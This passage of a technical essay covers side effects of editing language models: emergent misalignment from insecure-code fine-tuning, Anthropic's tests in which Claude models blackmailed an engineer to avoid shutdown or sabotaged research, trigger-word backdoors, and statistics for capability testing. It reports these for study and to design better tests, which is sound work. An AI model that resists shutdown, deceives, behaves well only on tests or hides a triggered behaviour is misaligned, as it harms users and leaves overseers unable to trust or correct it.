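Jung and colleagues' bound, like the other geometric guarantees, covers only the reference data, so an edit can stay within every limit the developer set and still change the model's answers to questions outside that data. Some edits change behaviour much more widely than their training examples would suggest, while others have little effect outside situations like those examples.

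### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no accompanying comment. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman.

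On a selected set of such questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for a security class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content. A base model trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training.

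The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested safeguards only with such requests could have approved the models. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers inside a Python template, which resembled the training data, the misalignment rate rose in all the insecure-code models, including some that had shown no emergent misalignment when asked the same questions in plain text.

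Stopping training early doesn't look like a simple remedy. After about 40 training steps, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights trained on insecure code began to score differently on misalignment measures from one trained on secure code. The model had begun to learn the coding task by then but was still improving, so stopping there would have lost part of the intended change.

Few developers would train a model on insecure code and release it. But to subtract a flattery vector, they first have to train a copy of the model to flatter, and that training could also change the copy's general character.

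Removing an unwanted refusal can also have broad effects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop refusing requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity, and found that this could cause emergent misalignment. A developer might want to make a similar edit for a good reason, such as to help security staff with legitimate questions.

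Suresh and Hariharan found that safeguards weakened after thousands of harmless factual edits with AlphaEdit. General knowledge declined at about the same point, so the weaker safeguards may have been part of a wider breakdown rather than a specific effect on safety. Either way, testing only the edited facts would have missed the weakened safeguards.

### Why training finds the broad solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine alone or about everything, and both solutions fit the training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, investigated why training tends to find the general solution.

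They first had to produce a model with the narrow solution. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't work. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with less than that it learned neither solution well. They succeeded by minimising

L_med(θ + Δ) + λ × KL_other(θ + Δ).

L_med is the loss on the bad medical advice. KL_other is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on advice in other fields, such as finance, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

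| Turner and colleagues' training method | Bad answers to medical questions (%) | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60 | about 40 |
| Bad advice diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | under 5 | 0 |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65 | 0 |

They then compared the broad and narrow solutions in three versions of the experiment. One trained a single steering vector, and the other two trained LoRA additions of different sizes. All three trained only in the middle layer of a 48-layer model. In each version they rescaled the finished update and measured L_med at every length. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with a shorter update.

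Next they tested stability by replacing an update x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this turns the update without changing its length. With ε = 0.1, for example, it turns by about 6 degrees. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one. Finally, they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the medical data. The model became broadly misaligned.

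In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests why the broad solution fits the medical data better. A narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and even rare mistakes can add a lot to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the broad model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The narrow model does the same on 98% of the questions, but treats the other 2% as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is 0.24, more than twice the broad model's. The researchers hadn't yet tested this explanation.

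A reader objected that the narrow model's higher loss is unsurprising, because its training also had to satisfy a penalty. That is a fair objection to the comparison of losses, but the return to the broad solution is better evidence. Removing a penalty explains why the weights would move, but not why they would move towards general misbehaviour. The return also suggests that no high barrier in the medical loss separates the two solutions, at least along the path that training took. If so, the two solutions are another example of connected models that behave very differently outside the data used to measure the loss.

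In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions without a penalty. They varied how the learning rate changed during training, hoping to reach a different minimum. None of the 29 schedules combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour on other questions. They tested only one model and one type of training data, but the result fits Turner and colleagues' account.

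This geometry explains which solution training tends to reach, but a developer can't tell from the medical loss which one the model has learned. Turner and colleagues obtained the narrow model by measuring changes in other fields throughout training. CrispEdit uses curvature to limit the same quantity. Turner and colleagues' penalty also worked on the general test questions, which were not requests for advice in the penalised fields. Penalising changes to a developer's list of capabilities may therefore protect some abilities that aren't on the list, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

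With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at the normal strength of the update, but became broadly misaligned when Turner and colleagues scaled the update up. The penalty had suppressed the broad behaviour without removing it from the edit direction. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the update didn't bring the behaviour back.

### Edits that spread too little

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix a serious failure in its Claude models. Tests placed the models in fictional scenarios, each with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

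To fix this, the researchers first generated thousands of similar situations, kept the replies in which Claude didn't take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those replies. This had little effect. They then produced new replies with extra instructions that led Claude to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. A third dataset contained no such tests and instead showed Claude giving careful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own.

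| Kutasov and colleagues' training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour in the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22 |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

On the original tests, the last two models look equally good. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like situations didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score in one such audit. The same problem appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like situations. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models.

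Training on the test also makes the test less useful. A low misbehaviour score would have been some evidence of good behaviour in general before the training, but afterwards it may show only that the model has learned to handle the kind of situation in the test. Small details can determine whether that learned behaviour carries over to another situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

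Lindsey (2026) similarly writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, in Anthropic's wider experience, alignment training often generalises poorly and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

However, targeted training can also improve behaviour outside the tests used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and in audits with longer conversations, and they largely preserved general capability. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged fixes that suited only one test. Anthropic cautions in its summary that such audits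 are only a proxy for behaviour in real use, and that the researchers didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

When a developer edits a chatbot to reduce flattery, a low loss on the edit data is compatible with three outcomes, and the developer has to test for all of them. The chatbot may flatter less in general, flatter less only in conversations like the training examples, or change in ways that have nothing to do with flattery.

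### Comparing the same questions before and after

The most efficient way to measure damage to a capability is to give the original and edited models the same questions. Suppose the original model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. The edited model gets 30 of those wrong but correctly answers 20 that the original got wrong, so the score falls from 75% to 74%. Both models are right or both are wrong on the other 950 questions, so those questions don't contribute to the difference in scores.

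If b is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right, the drop in accuracy is b − c. For a small drop, its standard error is approximately

√((b + c)/n),

where n is the number of questions. In the example this is 0.7 percentage points. If each model had answered its own random set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been 1.9 points, mostly because one set might happen to be harder than the other.

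A developer usually wants to rule out a drop of some size m, rather than to show that the score hasn't changed at all. An edit that truly lowers accuracy by m should pass the test at most 5% of the time, and an edit that does no damage should pass at least 80% of the time. The number of questions needed is then about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (b + c)/m².

The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If 5% of the answers change between right and wrong, ruling out a one-point drop takes about 3,100 questions. About 155 answers would change, and the edit would pass if it spoiled at most ten more answers than it corrected. If each model answered different questions and accuracies were near 75%, the developer would need about 23,000 questions per model.

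| Share of answers that change | To rule out a 2-point drop | To rule out a 1-point drop | To rule out a half-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 5% | 770 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 6,200 | 24,700 |

(The approximation is rough in the top left, where only about six answers would change.)

Many published tests are too small to rule out small drops in capability. Ikram and colleagues' GSM8K scores for CrispEdit move in steps of half a point, which suggests they used 200 questions. At that size, a single score near 75% has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Even a paired comparison in which 5% of the answers change has a standard error of 1.6 points, and could rule out only drops of about four points or more. The same comparison on the full GSM8K test set, with about 1,300 questions, could rule out drops of about 1.5 points or more. Developers can generate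 thousands of new arithmetic problems, but new exam questions in medicine or law cost much more.

An average across several tests can hide a loss in one skill, even when the average is precise. Averages appeal partly because they are more precise than single test results. Across five 200-question tests, the standard error of the average drop would be only 0.7 points under the same assumption.

Testing each capability separately requires more questions per test to avoid rejecting harmless edits. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% takes about 7,700 questions per test instead of 3,100. The developer doesn't need a stricter threshold to avoid approving harmful edits, because an edit that lowers any listed capability by a full point still has to pass that capability's test, and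 has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

Random sampling also makes it harder to compare the edited model with the original, because even the original gets different questions right on different runs. A developer can reduce this noise by collecting several replies to each question from both models and comparing the average scores. Always taking the most probable token removes most of the noise, but it hides the gradual loss of confidence that can precede a sudden failure.

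### A testing procedure for a large model

For an edit meant to make a large chatbot less flattering, the evidence supports the following procedure.

1. Before making the edit, list the capabilities and safeguards it should preserve, and set the largest acceptable drop for each. The arithmetic questions should include some without a suggested answer and some with right and wrong suggestions. The list should also cover accepting correct information from a reliable source, refusing dangerous requests, answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and open questions like those that revealed emergent misalignment.

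2. For the finished edit direction, compute the slope and curvature terms for each item on the list. A high value shows where damage is likely and where extra test questions would be most useful. A low value isn't a pass.

3. Try a range of coefficients on questions set aside for this purpose, perhaps from 0.25 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The values below 1 show whether a weaker edit would be enough. The values above 1 can expose behaviour that the edit direction contains but that doesn't appear at normal strength, as in Turner and colleagues' models with a weak penalty. Large enough coefficients will break any model, so the developer should look for fluent misbehaviour rather than nonsense.

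4. Choose the coefficient, then compare the original and edited models on new questions. Let both models write complete answers, because tests that supply part of the answer can make a broken edit look perfect. Report a result for each capability, and vary the format of the questions, including formats that resemble the edit's training data.

5. Keep some audits entirely separate from the edit. If the developer uses their scenarios to create training data or choose the coefficient, they no longer show whether the change generalises.

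6. Repeat the whole list after every later edit, and compare the result with the original model as well as the previous version. Five edits that each cost almost one point could all pass a one-point limit and together cost almost five. Later training can also undo an edit, as it did with Turner and colleagues' narrow models.

The list in the first step will always be incomplete, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues offer one way to extend it. They used a model's internal activations on a question, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to decide which open questions to test first, though a predictor fitted to one kind of harmful training might not work for another kind of edit.

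### Failures that can escape the tests

Some failures are too rare to find by testing a random sample of prompts. If an edited model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would be up to 1,000 harmful answers a day. Monitoring after release can find such cases, but only once users have seen them.

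Other side effects appear only under a particular condition. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. If the trigger occurs in one message in a million, a random sample of 3,000 messages has about a 0.3% chance of including it. Repeating the same prompts doesn't help if none contains the trigger.

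A model's training data may also include descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its report on the blackmail scenarios, so the report couldn't have been in those models' pretraining data. A developer who runs a well-known public test on a newer model can't rule out that the model was trained on descriptions of it, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use.

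Testers may learn less from a model's answers and written reasoning as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Two versions of such a model could give the same answers for different reasons, with nothing in the text to distinguish them. Anthropic's interpretability team is developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activations, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
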